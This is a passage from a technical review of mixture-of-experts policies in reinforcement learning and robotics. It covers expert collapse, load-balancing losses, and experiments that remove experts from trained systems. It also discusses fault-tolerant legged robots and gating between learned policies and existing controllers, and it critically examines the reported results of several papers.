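Rerouting also requires another competent expert, and training makes one less likely to develop. The factor gᵢ scales the updates to each expert as well as the updates to its score. With weights of 0.7 and 0.01, the second expert's updates are about 70 times smaller for the same error, so its Q-value stays low and its weight falls further. Under hard routing, an expert receives no update from inputs for which it isn't selected.

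This is how expert collapse begins, and small differences at the start of training can determine which experts the gate keeps using. Carius and colleagues warn that if a gate selects too sharply, an unlucky start can lead it to ignore some experts entirely, so they never learn.

A gate can put all its weight on one expert even without feedback between the gate and the experts. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), about models that forecast time series, removes one such feedback loop and notes that an expert that is better on every input would still end up with all the weight. Several experts stay in use only if they are better on different inputs. This is a problem for redundancy, because a good spare may be slightly worse than the main expert on every input. Keeping the spare trained adds nothing to the return while the main expert works.

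*GaP-MoE* (2026) notes that researchers use "collapse" both when a gate relies on only a few experts and when the experts become too alike. Yang and colleagues call the first "router collapse" and reserve "expert collapse" for the second.

### Load balancing

The penalty for uneven use that Vincze and colleagues added is an example of a load-balancing loss. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set the pattern with

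L = w × (standard deviation of the loads / mean load)²

where an expert's load is an estimate of how many inputs in a batch the gate sends to it, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If three experts get 70%, 20% and 10% of the inputs, the squared ratio is 0.62. With equal use it is zero. *SAC-MoE* (2025) uses this loss for control problems, and *LooperMuscle* (2026) adds a load-balancing penalty to the gate of a humanoid robot so that no single expert takes over. Outside reinforcement learning, *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts* (2021) reports that one common way of training the gate succeeded only with a load-balancing loss.

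Yang and colleagues tested the effect directly by training without their balancing loss, which is the sum of (fₖ − 1/K)² over the K experts, where fₖ is the fraction of decisions that go to expert k. Without it, nearly all decisions went to one expert and the success rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, slightly below the 88.3% of a single-expert policy. These rates are averages over three training runs, and the drop amounts to about nine of the 140 test tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

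A second penalty in the same system keeps the experts different from one another. Without it, the experts converged to identical policies and the success rate was 88.3%. The penalty therefore improves the policy, but it does so by removing overlap that would help if an expert crashed. Any of four identical experts could replace any other, although all four would share the same errors from training.

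Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, used load balancing on a real robot arm that learns from camera images. At each step the gate selects 4 of 16 experts. The loss averages the gate's weights pᵢ over a batch and adds

0.002 × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

to the training objective, which is lowest when the experts share the work equally. The arm learned to insert pegs, thread a cable into two slots and play miniature golf, with an average success rate of 83%. When an ordinary network replaced the mixture, this fell to about 59%. But that comparison removes the whole mixture rather than the balancing loss, so it doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

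Huang and colleagues attribute the mixture's gain to less interference between tasks. In simulation, a single network that learned to open and close doors, drawers and windows succeeded in every closing task but in only 82% of opening tasks. The mixture succeeded in all of them. On a hammering task, mixtures of 4, 8 and 32 experts performed similarly as long as four were active. The experiment did not disable any experts, so it did not test whether the additional ones could replace one that failed.

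Experts can stay specialised under such a loss because it applies to averages over many inputs. If a robot spends a third of its time each on flat ground, stairs and slopes, a gate that always uses the matching expert balances the load perfectly but leaves every expert without a backup. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) found something similar in image classifiers, where load balancing evened out the use of the experts but most still specialised in one or two classes of image. In MENTOR, one expert remained highly active throughout a simulated assembly task while others took over particular stages, so some experts probably matter far more than others at a given moment.

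Evening out the gate's weights within each state might make the experts more redundant, because several of them would then train on the same states. Willi and colleagues added a penalty of this general kind, which made the gate's choices more uniform and reduced specialisation. The scores barely changed, at 0.72 with the penalty and 0.70 without it when the agents learned all three games at once. If that held for larger tasks, designers could get overlapping experts with little loss in performance. Willi and colleagues didn't test whether those experts could cover for one another.

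If an expert breaks during training, a load-balancing loss also penalizes the gate for using it less. In MENTOR, the penalty would rise by only about 0.0001 if the gate stopped using one of the 16 experts and divided the work equally among the other 15. The gate would probably still move away from a broken expert that noticeably lowered the return, but a much higher penalty could keep that expert in use.

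## What happens when an expert is removed from a trained system?

The most direct test of whether other experts can take over is to disable one in a trained system and measure how much performance drops. Researchers have done this with language models and with small networks that solve laboratory tasks. All the systems in this section learned from examples rather than from rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The results also depend on whether the gate receives any signal that an expert is missing, and on whether the software rescales the gate's weights on the remaining experts.

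### Three removal experiments

*Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combined seven existing language models. For each question, a gate scores all seven and selects the top three. The highest-scoring model writes the answer, and small connecting layers let it draw on the internal computations of the other two. Training changed only the gate and the connecting layers.

They then removed one model at a time without changing the gate. Average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming was 60.53% with all seven models and between 59.08% and 59.96% with one missing. The losses ranged from 0.57 to 1.45 points and averaged about 1.01, although the text of the paper gives the average as 0.57. Even the worst result was well above the best single model's 54.56%.

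The gate received no signal that a model was missing, and there were no weights to rescale because the scores only determine which models take part. Fein-Ashley and colleagues don't say whether the fourth-ranked model replaced a missing top-three model or the system continued with two. Either way, the system never used the missing model, so coverage was perfect. The experiment therefore measured how well the other models performed, but didn't test whether the system could detect the failure.

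The averages also include many questions that the removal couldn't have affected. If the gate selected all seven models equally often, each would be in the top three for about 43% of questions. An average loss of 1.01 points would then mean a loss of about 2.4 points on the questions for which the gate had selected the missing model.

That is still small, and two features of the system probably help explain it. Each expert is a complete language model that can attempt any question, which makes it more like a member of a voting ensemble than a specialist. Removing the model that specialises in mathematics, for example, cut the score by 0.75 points on the mathematics test and 1.08 on the programming test. Training also penalised changes in the output caused by random changes to the selection of models. This directly encourages the models to be interchangeable, but how much it contributed is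 unknown because there was no removal test without the penalty.

The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. The table for smaller pools of models gives an accuracy of 58.46% with six models, which should match one of the results for removing a single model but is lower than all of them. If that figure is right, removing the model missing from that pool lowered accuracy by about two points. Accuracy falls to 53.06% with three models and 45.20% with one.

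Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*. They used supervised learning to train small networks on 82 tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a stimulus and responding after a delay. Each network had three layers, each with its own gate and three experts. Two experts were recurrent networks of 16 and 32 neurons, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. The third passed its input on unchanged. The layer's output was a weighted sum of the three experts' outputs.

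After training, Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose weight was below 0.025 at a given time step. Average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 16.4% according to the text, or to 15.1% according to a figure caption. The gates received no signal that anything was missing. The paper doesn't say whether the other weights were rescaled, but rescaling would have made little immediate difference, because at most two of the three experts in a layer can have weights below 0.025, so the remaining weights add up to more than 0.95.

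This test was harsher than removing one expert because it could block six of the nine experts at once, and it blocked them throughout the task. But the gates had given each blocked expert less than 2.5% of the weight in its layer.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed the experts with the highest weights. They mainly studied OLMoE, a language model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. The gate in each layer selects eight experts for every token (a word or part of a word). They replaced the outputs of the top-weighted experts with zero, at one token and in one layer at a time. They did this after the gate had made its selection, and they describe no rescaling of the other weights.

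The measure of harm is the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token. The table shows the increase in loss, averaged over 500 tokens.

| Layer, counting from 0 | Top expert removed | Top seven of eight removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 (the last) | 0.082 | 0.431 |

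An increase in loss of 0.083 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 means it falls by about 35%. The average for the last layer is misleading because the median increase there was below 0.02 even with seven experts removed, so at least half of the tokens were almost unaffected. For the worst-affected 5% of tokens, however, the loss rose by at least 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less. A walking robot with the same pattern, with most steps unharmed and one in twenty badly wrong, would probably fall within seconds.

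OLMoE's tolerance in the earlier layers may not carry over to robots. Each layer of a language model like OLMoE adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so most of the information bypasses the missing experts. Removing one expert changed this total about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. In a policy with a single set of experts whose outputs go straight to the motors, no information bypasses the experts and no later layer can correct the result. Engmann and colleagues also removed experts for only one token at a time, whereas a crashed expert would be missing for every token routed to it.

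### Does the gate's weight show how important an expert is?

The experiments suggest that gate weight is a poor guide to which expert to duplicate when a designer can add only one spare. Experts with almost no weight were essential in the networks of Cook and colleagues, while removing the experts that OLMoE's gate weighted most heavily usually did little harm.

Engmann and colleagues removed experts from three language models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 tokens in each of five layers per model, they compared the harm from removing the active expert with the highest weight to the harm from removing the one with the lowest. They report a reliable difference in only one of the 15 cases, the last layer of OLMoE, where it was a small 0.23 standard deviations.

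Even the last-layer result for OLMoE is doubtful. The paper uses two statistical tests for each comparison and treats a result as noise if they disagree. This rule excluded a Qwen finding on a different measure of importance, which passed the first test's threshold but had p = 0.036 on the second. The OLMoE result has p = 0.0013 on the first test and 0.019 on the second, while the corrected threshold was 0.01. Applied the same way, the rule would exclude this result too.

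Engmann and colleagues also tried four statistics collected over a large body of text, including how often the gate selects an expert and the average weight it gives that expert when it does. None of them reliably predicted the harm from removing an expert in any of the layers tested. Developers who shrink language models often rank experts by such statistics, remove the lowest-ranked ones and retrain the model to recover its performance. Engmann and colleagues suggest that this works because removing almost any expert from the early layers is harmless. A robot that loses an expert while climbing stairs has no time to retrain.

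An expert's weight differs from its importance partly because the weight only multiplies the expert's output. An expert with weight 0.02 and output 50 contributes as much to a sum as one with weight 1 and output 1. The outputs of Cook and colleagues' recurrent experts have no upper limit, so some of the blocked experts may have contributed far more than expected from their weights.

It also matters what the other experts would do instead. In a policy that averages commands, masking expert i changes the combined command a by

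gᵢ / (1 − gᵢ) × (a − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the command of the missing expert. If that command was the same as the average, masking changes nothing, however large the weight. Two identical stairs experts with a weight of 0.5 each could replace each other perfectly. But in an experiment that doesn't rescale the weights, losing either one would halve the command, so both would look indispensable.

Average weights can also mislead because they depend on how often a situation arises. An expert that restores the robot's balance after a stumble might have an average weight of 1% because stumbles are rare. If no other expert can do this, losing it could still cause most of the robot's falls.

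### Training with experts missing

If a trained system depends on all its experts, one remedy is expert dropout, and Cook and colleagues tried a form of it. At each time step, an expert with weight w below 0.1 was switched off at random with probability

β (1 − w / 0.1)

and experts with larger weights always stayed on. With β = 0.8, the setting they chose, an expert with a weight of 0.05 was off 40% of the time.

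Networks trained with dropout lost much less accuracy when they could no longer use the low-weighted experts. Their accuracy fell from 85.8% to 74.4% according to the text, or from 86.5% to 77.7% according to the caption. But even with all experts available, they were about 12 points less accurate than the networks trained without dropout, which reached 98.2%. Cook and colleagues call the effect on performance relatively minor, which seems to understate it. On these figures, dropout would improve average accuracy only if the low-weighted experts were missing more than about 16 to 18% of the time.

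This kind of dropout also never removes an expert that has a tenth or more of the weight. It trains the network to work without low-weight experts, whereas the usual robustness claim is about losing the dominant one.

In another test, closer to that case, they disabled the largest expert in every layer of their final model, which had been trained with dropout and a penalty for using large experts. The model could still do the easy tasks, but its accuracy on hard tasks fell considerably. The networks trained without these additions dropped to near chance on every task. The final model mostly did the easy tasks without its large experts, so disabling the largest ones affected those tasks less. On the hard tasks, the smaller experts could not adequately replace them.

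A much earlier design made missing experts a normal part of training. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed Learning@home, a system for training large networks on volunteers' home computers. They expected 5 to 20% of the computers to fail at least once a day. The gate selects a few experts, which may be on different machines. The software leaves out any expert that doesn't respond in time, so the gate doesn't need a record of which machines are down.

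Ryabinin and Gusev tested the effect of expert failures on handwritten digit recognition and on a language model, with each expert failing to respond 10% of the time. The language model had 16 layers and used four experts in each, so an average pass would have missed about six of the 64 selected experts. They found that these failures improved the language model, probably by keeping it from overfitting a small dataset.

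They also expected this kind of training to give the experts overlapping skills, but they didn't test this by permanently removing an expert. An expert that doesn't respond to a tenth of requests still handles the rest and gets plenty of training. The design handles permanent losses separately, by having another computer download the latest saved copy of the expert. That fixes a crash completely but would also restore anything the expert had learned wrongly.

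Masking experts that time out does not protect against an expert that returns a wrong answer. Ryabinin and Gusev warn that a single expert returning incorrect values could compromise the whole network's output and damage neighbouring experts during training. They suggest comparing the experts' outputs and ignoring outliers, but they did not test this.

The effect also depends on which experts are removed together. In *MoEC*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a system with 64 experts to translate English into German, using one expert per token. They added a penalty that pushed the gate to give similar probabilities to all the experts within a group of eight. During training, they also removed some experts at random from the gate's list of candidates, either within each group or from the whole set. The table gives translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

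| Share of experts removed during training | Within each group | From the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.21 | 32.21 |
| 25% | 32.32 | 31.88 |
| 50% | 32.50 | 31.53 |
| 75% | 32.02 | 29.73 |

When the removals were spread evenly over the groups, every group kept some experts, and moderate dropout helped slightly. Xie and colleagues suggest that removing experts across the whole set does harm because it sometimes takes away all the suitable ones, so the gate has to send the token to an unsuitable expert, which then trains on it. This is plausible when 75% of the experts are removed, since a given group would lose all eight members about 9% of the time. At 50% this would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so there must be another cause as well, perhaps that only a few members of each group suit a given token.

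Xie and colleagues did not remove experts after training, so their results don't show how well the members of a group would replace one another. But the results suggest that some overlap need not reduce performance. Without dropout, groups of four and eight scored 32.16 and 32.21, compared with 30.59 for the same number of experts without groups. Groups of 16 scored only 29.98, presumably because the experts had become too general. For a walking robot, the equivalent would be to train a few experts on stairs and never let dropout disable all of them at once.

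### A removal test for reinforcement learning

The closest experiment to removing one expert from a robot policy removed all but one. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, trained a robot arm by imitation, with a gate that picks one of five experts for each decision. They then tested each expert alone at rearranging a cup, folding a towel and pushing objects. Single experts succeeded in 47 to 70% of trials, compared with 87% for the full policy.

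Each expert could therefore often finish a task that the gate would normally have divided among several. An ordinary policy without experts, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in only 23% of trials on these three tasks. But the experts differ in only about a quarter of the main network's layers and share the rest, which probably explains much of the overlap in what they can do and also means that a fault in the shared layers would affect them all. With about ten trials per task, the gap between the best single expert and the full policy is only five trials out of 30, which could be chance.

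For reinforcement learning, a proper test would start with a trained mixture whose gate and experts no longer change. The researcher would run it in a simulator until the gate gives most of the weight to one expert, save the state, and make that expert fail for the rest of the episode. The timing matters because an expert that the gate isn't using can fail without any effect. The researcher would then rerun the episode from the saved state under several other conditions. The success rates in this table are invented.

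| Condition after the failure | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| No failure, for comparison | 95% |
| The expert fails and the gate stays as it was | 40% |
| The software masks the expert and rescales the other weights | 75% |
| The software masks the expert and weights the others equally | 60% |
| The best remaining expert acts alone | 80% |

With these numbers, detecting the failure and masking the expert would save 35 episodes in every hundred. Masking does better than equal weights, so the gate's ranking of the other experts is still useful after the loss. But one of those experts does better still when it acts alone, so the gated combination is not the best use of the remaining experts. To choose that expert fairly, the researcher must pick it on one set of episodes and score it on another.

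In a further condition, the researcher would retrain a copy of the gate with the failed expert missing and the other experts unchanged, to see how much a better gate could recover. If this raised the success rate to 88%, the remaining gap of seven points would be a reasonable estimate of what the policy lost because no other expert had the necessary skill, though the retraining might not find the best gate.

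The researcher should test outputs that are silent, stuck, or plausible but wrong, because they may do different amounts of damage before anything intervenes. Only the condition with the unchanged gate needs repeating for each type of failure, since masking removes the expert's output whatever it was. The researcher could also delay the masking by a tenth of a second or a full second to see how quickly a monitor would have to react.

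This test needs little equipment. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from an 80% one would take roughly 1,100 episodes per condition if each condition used separate episodes. Restarting every condition from the same saved states should reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between states cancel out. On a real robot, the test would be slow and would probably cause damage.

Researchers should report the results for each expert separately. If losing any one of seven experts has no effect but losing the eighth cuts the success rate from 95% to 15%, the average loss is only ten points, even though the policy depends on the eighth expert. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on several training runs, since Anderson and Hong found that the number of experts a gate uses can vary from run to run. The count should exclude experts that the gate never uses.

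## Do mixture-of-experts policies withstand faults and disturbances better than single policies?

In several studies, a mixture of experts performs better than a single policy when a motor fails, an object is displaced or conditions differ from those in training. The experts themselves nearly always work properly in these tests, so the results are evidence about specialisation, not about replacing a failed expert. The cause of the improvement is often uncertain. The gate may choose well, or the experts may have learned better by dividing the work, in which case any reliable way of selecting them would work. The mixture may also perform better because it has more parameters than the single policy.

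### A robot with disabled legs

In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, to keep moving over rough ground after its leg motors fail. They used four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. (One figure caption lists the right hind leg instead of the left.) They left out the mirror-image faults because the robot's body is symmetrical.

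Each condition has its own expert, because the robot has to move very differently in each. An intact robot trots. A robot with one dead leg has to shift its weight over the other three, and a robot without hind legs often has to drag its body along the ground. The reward also changes with the fault, so a robot with two dead legs gets no reward for holding its body at the normal height.

A separate fault-detection network, not a learned gate, determines which expert runs. It receives a short history of the robot's sensor readings, including joint positions and speeds, and computes a probability for each of the four conditions. The policy then runs only the one of its four experts that matches the diagnosis. The network needs a history because a single reading may not reveal a dead motor. The simulator supplies the correct condition during training, so the network learns from labelled examples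 and not from the reward.

Using a detector to select the expert avoids the slow learning and expert collapse that can affect a learned gate. But the detector monitors only the motors, so if the expert for two dead hind legs crashed, the detector would still select it, and no other expert has learned to drag the body.

Turrisi and colleagues compared the mixture with a single policy on 8,192 simulated robots. Both learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. With no fault, the two earned about the same reward. When one leg had failed, the mixture earned more, and its reward varied less between robots. Its advantage was largest when both hind legs had failed. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

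Turrisi and colleagues also tried the mixture on a real Go2. An operator steered it over rocks, switched off both hind legs, and steered it back across flat ground to its starting point on its front legs alone. The operator then switched the hind legs back on, disabled the left one, and sent the robot over the same rocks on three legs. They report no success rates for this trial and no run with the single policy, so the trial shows that the method can work on hardware but not that it works better than the single policy.

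The experiment didn't include a learned gate, so it can't show whether one would have done as well as the detector. The single policy may also have had less information, because the inputs that Turrisi and colleagues list for it don't include the diagnosis. It apparently had to infer the fault from the robot's recent movements. A single policy that received the diagnosis as an extra input would have been a fairer comparison.

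Size is another difference. The abstract describes the single policies as "of comparable size", but a mixture whose experts are each as wide as the single network has more parameters in total, as Turrisi and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. They trained both kinds of policy with three hidden layers of 128, 64 or 32 units. The most useful comparison is between the smallest mixture and the largest single policy, which performed about equally well. If each expert is a complete network, four experts with 32 units per layer have as many weights in their input and output layers as one network with 128. Between the hidden layers they have a quarter as many:

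4 × 2 × 32² = 8,192, compared with 2 × 128² = 32,768

When the mixture had no more parameters than the single policy, the two performed equally well. Much of the mixture's advantage at equal width could therefore come from its extra parameters. The parameter count is rough because it leaves out the encoder that the experts share and the critic, a network that estimates returns during training and also has separate experts.

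The mixture was at a disadvantage because each expert had less training data than the single policy. Turrisi and colleagues trained with more than 16,384 simulated robots at once, about 4,096 for each condition. Each expert learned only from the robots with its own fault, which made its updates noisier than the single policy's. The problem would grow with the number of faults. Covering every combination of up to two failed legs would take 11 experts, with about 1,500 robots for each if the total stayed the same.

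### Blending whole networks

An earlier four-legged robot adapted to changing situations with a learned gate and no diagnosis. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion*, published in the journal *Science Robotics*, gave the robot eight experts and called the design MELA, for multi-expert learning architecture. Its gate averages the parameters of the experts instead of their commands. If Wᵢ stands for all the weights and biases of expert i, then at every step the robot uses a new network with parameters

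W(s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) Wᵢ

Averaging parameters can give a very different result from averaging outputs. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 twice, and another multiplies it by −2 twice. Both return four times the input, but a network with the average of their parameters multiplies by 0 and always returns 0. The experts therefore have to learn parameters that work when blended. In MELA, the experts start as copies of two policies, one for trotting and one for getting up after a fall, and then train together with the gate.

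Yang, Yuan and colleagues chose the number of experts by listing seven situations, such as lying on the back, balancing while standing and steering left. They added an eighth expert for skills they could not easily foresee. They call it redundant, but it isn't a spare for any of the other seven. Using more than eight experts increased training time without improving performance, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain how well the robot did. This result doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of specialisation.

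The real robot trotted, steered and recovered from falls with a single policy of this kind. Yang, Yuan and colleagues estimate that a robot that loses its balance has about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prevent a fall, and they prefer continuous blending partly because the robot doesn't have to wait for a switch. The same time limit applies to a fault detector like the one on the Go2, which needs several readings before it can diagnose a fault.

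However, a failed expert would be harder to contain when parameters are blended than when commands are averaged. In MELA, a broken expert with a weight of 0.2 would contribute a fifth of every parameter in the network, but its effect on the command could be much larger or smaller than a fifth.

### Recovering from a disturbance

In *MoE-DP*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested recovery on robot arms that learn by imitation, so their results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. They started from a diffusion policy, which begins with a random sequence of movements and refines it in steps to suit the camera images. They inserted a layer of 8 or 16 experts between the network that processes the images and the part that generates the movements. The gate selects two or four experts at a time, which output features for the rest of the network, not commands for the arm.

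The experimenters disturbed the task by putting the object back where it had started after the arm had grasped it. To recover, the policy had to detect that the hand was empty and repeat the grasp. The ordinary diffusion policy often continued as if the arm still held the object.

In six simulated tasks with seven such disturbances, the average success rate was 17.8% for the ordinary policy and 53.8% for the mixture. (The rate roughly tripled, rising by 36 percentage points, which the abstract wrongly describes as a 36% relative improvement.) The gain varied widely by task. Success rose from 2% to 98% in a table-clearing task and from 12% to 83% in a kitchen-clearing task, and these two account for about two thirds of the total gain. In a task where the arm put away a mug, success rose only from 33% to 35%.

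Without disturbances, the mixture averaged 79% and the ordinary policy 74%, but that difference comes entirely from the kitchen-clearing task, and the mixture did slightly worse on average in the other five. On a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task, the success rate after a disturbance was 71% for the mixture and 28% for the ordinary policy.

Cheng and colleagues train the gate with two penalties, a load-balancing loss and the average entropy of the gate's weights, which is lowest when the gate puts all the weight on one expert in each state. They removed the penalties in turn on three of the tasks. The table gives success rates after a disturbance, with the ordinary policy's results from the main experiment for comparison.

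| Policy | Putting away a hammer | Clearing a kitchen | Clearing a table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 17.3% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Mixture, no penalties | 22.7% | 54.7% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| Mixture, load balancing only | 19.7% | 65.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Mixture, entropy penalty only | 26.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| Mixture, both penalties | 33.3% | 82.7% | 98.0% | 71.3% |

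About half of the gain appeared without either penalty. With load balancing alone, the gate used all the experts but they didn't specialise, and the policy did no better than with neither penalty. With the entropy penalty alone, the gate collapsed onto a few experts and left most of the others untrained, yet the policy recovered more often. A clear division of labour therefore seems to matter more for recovery than the number of experts in use.

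It is harder to say why even a mixture without penalties did so much better than the ordinary policy. Cheng and colleagues state that the two had similar capacity, so the number of parameters probably isn't the cause. But they didn't test a single larger expert in the same position, which would have shown whether the policy needs several experts or just an extra layer there. They also tuned the number of experts and the strength of the penalties for each task, but mostly kept the ordinary policy's original settings. Each simulated result is the best success rate from about 50 tests during training, so these figures are all somewhat optimistic.

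The entropy penalty helps the arm recover from a lost object but would probably make it more vulnerable to the failure of an expert. The penalty trains the gate to rely on one expert for approaching an object, another for grasping it and another for moving it. If the grasping expert failed, the gate could have no suitable expert to select, even if it correctly detected that the arm needed to grasp again.

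Cheng and colleagues also let a person override the gate and choose the experts, so that the arm did its subtasks in an order not used in training. The arm succeeded in 25 of 30 trials. When a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, chose the experts instead, the arm succeeded in 16 of 30. The experts evidently hold separate skills that something other than the trained gate can select, which would be useful if the gate failed.

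### More experts or just a different network?

In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024), Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues replaced one layer of an Atari-playing network with a soft mixture of experts. For the Rainbow agent, going from one expert to eight raised the score by 20%, while making the ordinary layer eight times wider lowered it by about 40%. The gain remained when they shrank the experts so that the total number of parameters was about the same as in the original network, so extra capacity could not explain the improvement, though it could easily be mistaken for the cause.

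In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), who include many of the same researchers, later kept the gains with a single expert of suitable size. They attribute most of the improvement to tokenisation, which divides the processed image into pieces instead of flattening it into one long list of numbers. The mixture had introduced this step along with the experts.

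This work measures return, not tolerance of failure, and so does *ScaleMoE* (2026). It reports higher returns on simulated control tasks with up to 64 experts than with single networks of similar or greater size, but a policy can score well with 64 experts and still depend on every one of them. In the experiments of Sokar and colleagues, a single expert gave the same benefit as several, so the benefit there can't have come from experts compensating for one another.

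### Unfamiliar objects and problems

Wan, Liu and Dong (2025), in *DexReMoE*, compared a mixture of experts with a one-expert version. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated three-fingered hand that faces downwards and turns an object in mid-air to a series of target orientations, and they counted consecutive successes. A policy trained on all the objects did well on most of them but almost never succeeded with some awkward shapes, such as aeroplanes whose wings jammed between the fingers.

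They made four copies of this policy and trained one further on a broad range of objects and the other three on aeroplanes, trains and complex animals. They then froze all four and trained only a soft gate. The table compares the mixture with the best of five single-policy methods on each measure and with two mixtures that use hard routing.

| Policy | Average, training objects | Worst training object | Worst new object |
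|---|---|---|---|
| Best single policy on that measure | 16.9 | 0.70 | 2.59 |
| SparseMoE, hard routing | 19.0 | 0.52 | 3.03 |
| Switch, hard routing | 18.3 | 0.66 | 2.27 |
| DexReMoE, soft mixing | 19.6 | 6.05 | 4.11 |

All three mixtures had a higher average than the single policies, but only soft mixing greatly improved the worst result on a training object. This suggests that specialisation, capacity or both raised the average, and that the way the gate combines the experts mattered for the hardest shapes. But the mixtures may differ in other ways, and a result for one object is less reliable than an average over many. The advantage was also much smaller on new objects.

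The hand did better on the worst objects with four experts than with one, six or eight. Wan and colleagues suggest that with more experts, each gets less data and the gate's task becomes harder. Extra capacity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although the specialists also received further training on the difficult shapes.

The gate receives only a description of the object's shape and its category label, and neither changes while the hand is turning the object. The weights it gives the experts therefore stay the same throughout. If an expert's output became stuck halfway through a rotation, the gate could not react.

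*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* also keeps the weights fixed, and uses a formula instead of a learned gate. Controller synthesis builds a controller that provably meets a specification. A program searches the states the system could reach, and the policy decides which possibility to explore next. In the experiment, the controller had to prevent collisions between aircraft waiting to land. The researchers varied the numbers of aircraft and altitude levels from 1 to 15 each, which gave 225 problems, and counted a problem as solved if the search finished within 10,000 steps.

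The researchers trained 60 experts on small problems with two or three aircraft. Each expert mainly solved problems like those it had trained on, so a combination could cover more of the range. Performance improved most when the mixture grew from one expert to two, and it levelled off after about three. The researchers describe the additional experts as mostly redundancy. That may be right, but they didn't disable any experts to test whether the others could replace them.

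Even the mixture with one expert solved more problems than the individual experts did, apparently because the system could choose a different expert for each problem. If so, part of the gain comes from selecting experts and doesn't require blending them. The researchers describe a version with hard selection but give no results for it. They also didn't train one larger network on all six of the small settings, so we don't know how much separate experts improve on a single policy with broader training.

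The formula gives expert i the score

ℓᵢ = aᵢ − Hᵢ + Mᵢ

and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Here aᵢ is higher if the expert solved similar problems in fewer steps. Hᵢ is the entropy of its choice of action in the initial state, a measure of how undecided it is, and Mᵢ is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions.

Rewarding confidence could give a failed expert more weight than a healthy one. An expert stuck on one action gives that action a probability of 1, so its entropy is 0 and its gap is 1, the best possible values. Suppose a healthy expert with an equally good record has an entropy of 1 and a gap of 0.3. The stuck expert would score 1.7 higher, get about 5.5 times as much weight, and keep that weight for the whole search.

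### When the expert itself is poor

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, come closer to testing an expert failure. Their expert is a controller that engineers might already have for a machine, and it helps a new policy learn by reinforcement learning. They compared five ways of combining the two on four simulated tasks: controlling water levels in linked tanks, flying an aircraft in a circle, heating a glass furnace and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They trained each method 50 or 100 times on each task, far more than most studies in this field.

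One method, which they call EDGE, has a gate based on uncertainty. Several critics estimate the value of the controller's action and of the new policy's action. For each action, the gate takes the lowest estimate and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

Q̌(s, a) = min Q(s, a) − κ (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a))

The controller then acts with probability

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q̌(s, controller's action) − Q̌(s, policy's action)) / τ))

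where κ sets the strength of the penalty and τ sets how sharply the gate responds to a difference. Suppose two critics value the controller's action at 10 and 8, and the policy's action at 12 and 5. The averages, 9 and 8.5, are nearly equal. With κ = 1, the cautious values are 6 and −2, and with τ = 4 the controller acts 88% of the time. The gate prefers the action whose value is more certain.

Berthelot and colleagues varied the gate but kept the controller and network design the same, so their results isolate the gate's effect unusually well. On the aircraft task, a gate that always chose the action with the higher minimum estimate scored 2,293. On its own, subtracting the penalty for disagreement raised the score to 5,468, and choosing at random with probability p(s) raised it to 6,109. Both changes together raised it to 6,230, so either one was enough for most of the gain.

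They explain that the simplest gate did poorly because it never tries the policy's action in states where the controller's action seems better, so the critics get no new evidence about the value of the policy's action. If a gate sometimes chooses the action that seems worse, the critics keep learning about both. In the tank task, however, all four gates scored about the same, so a better gate doesn't help in every task.

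The gate also depended on information about the controller. Berthelot and colleagues gave the critics and the policy the controller's internal state, such as its accumulated error. Without this information, EDGE's score on the aircraft task fell by about 70%.

Berthelot and colleagues then gave the controller randomly mistuned settings during training. EDGE scored −4,745 on the aircraft task, compared with about 6,230 after the same number of training steps with a well-tuned controller. This was clearly better than the −6,590 of a method that uses only the controller at first and then hands over to the new policy, and the researchers recommend EDGE as one of two methods for this situation. But an agent that trained for longer without any controller scored −6,099, not much worse than EDGE, so the gate gave little protection in absolute terms.

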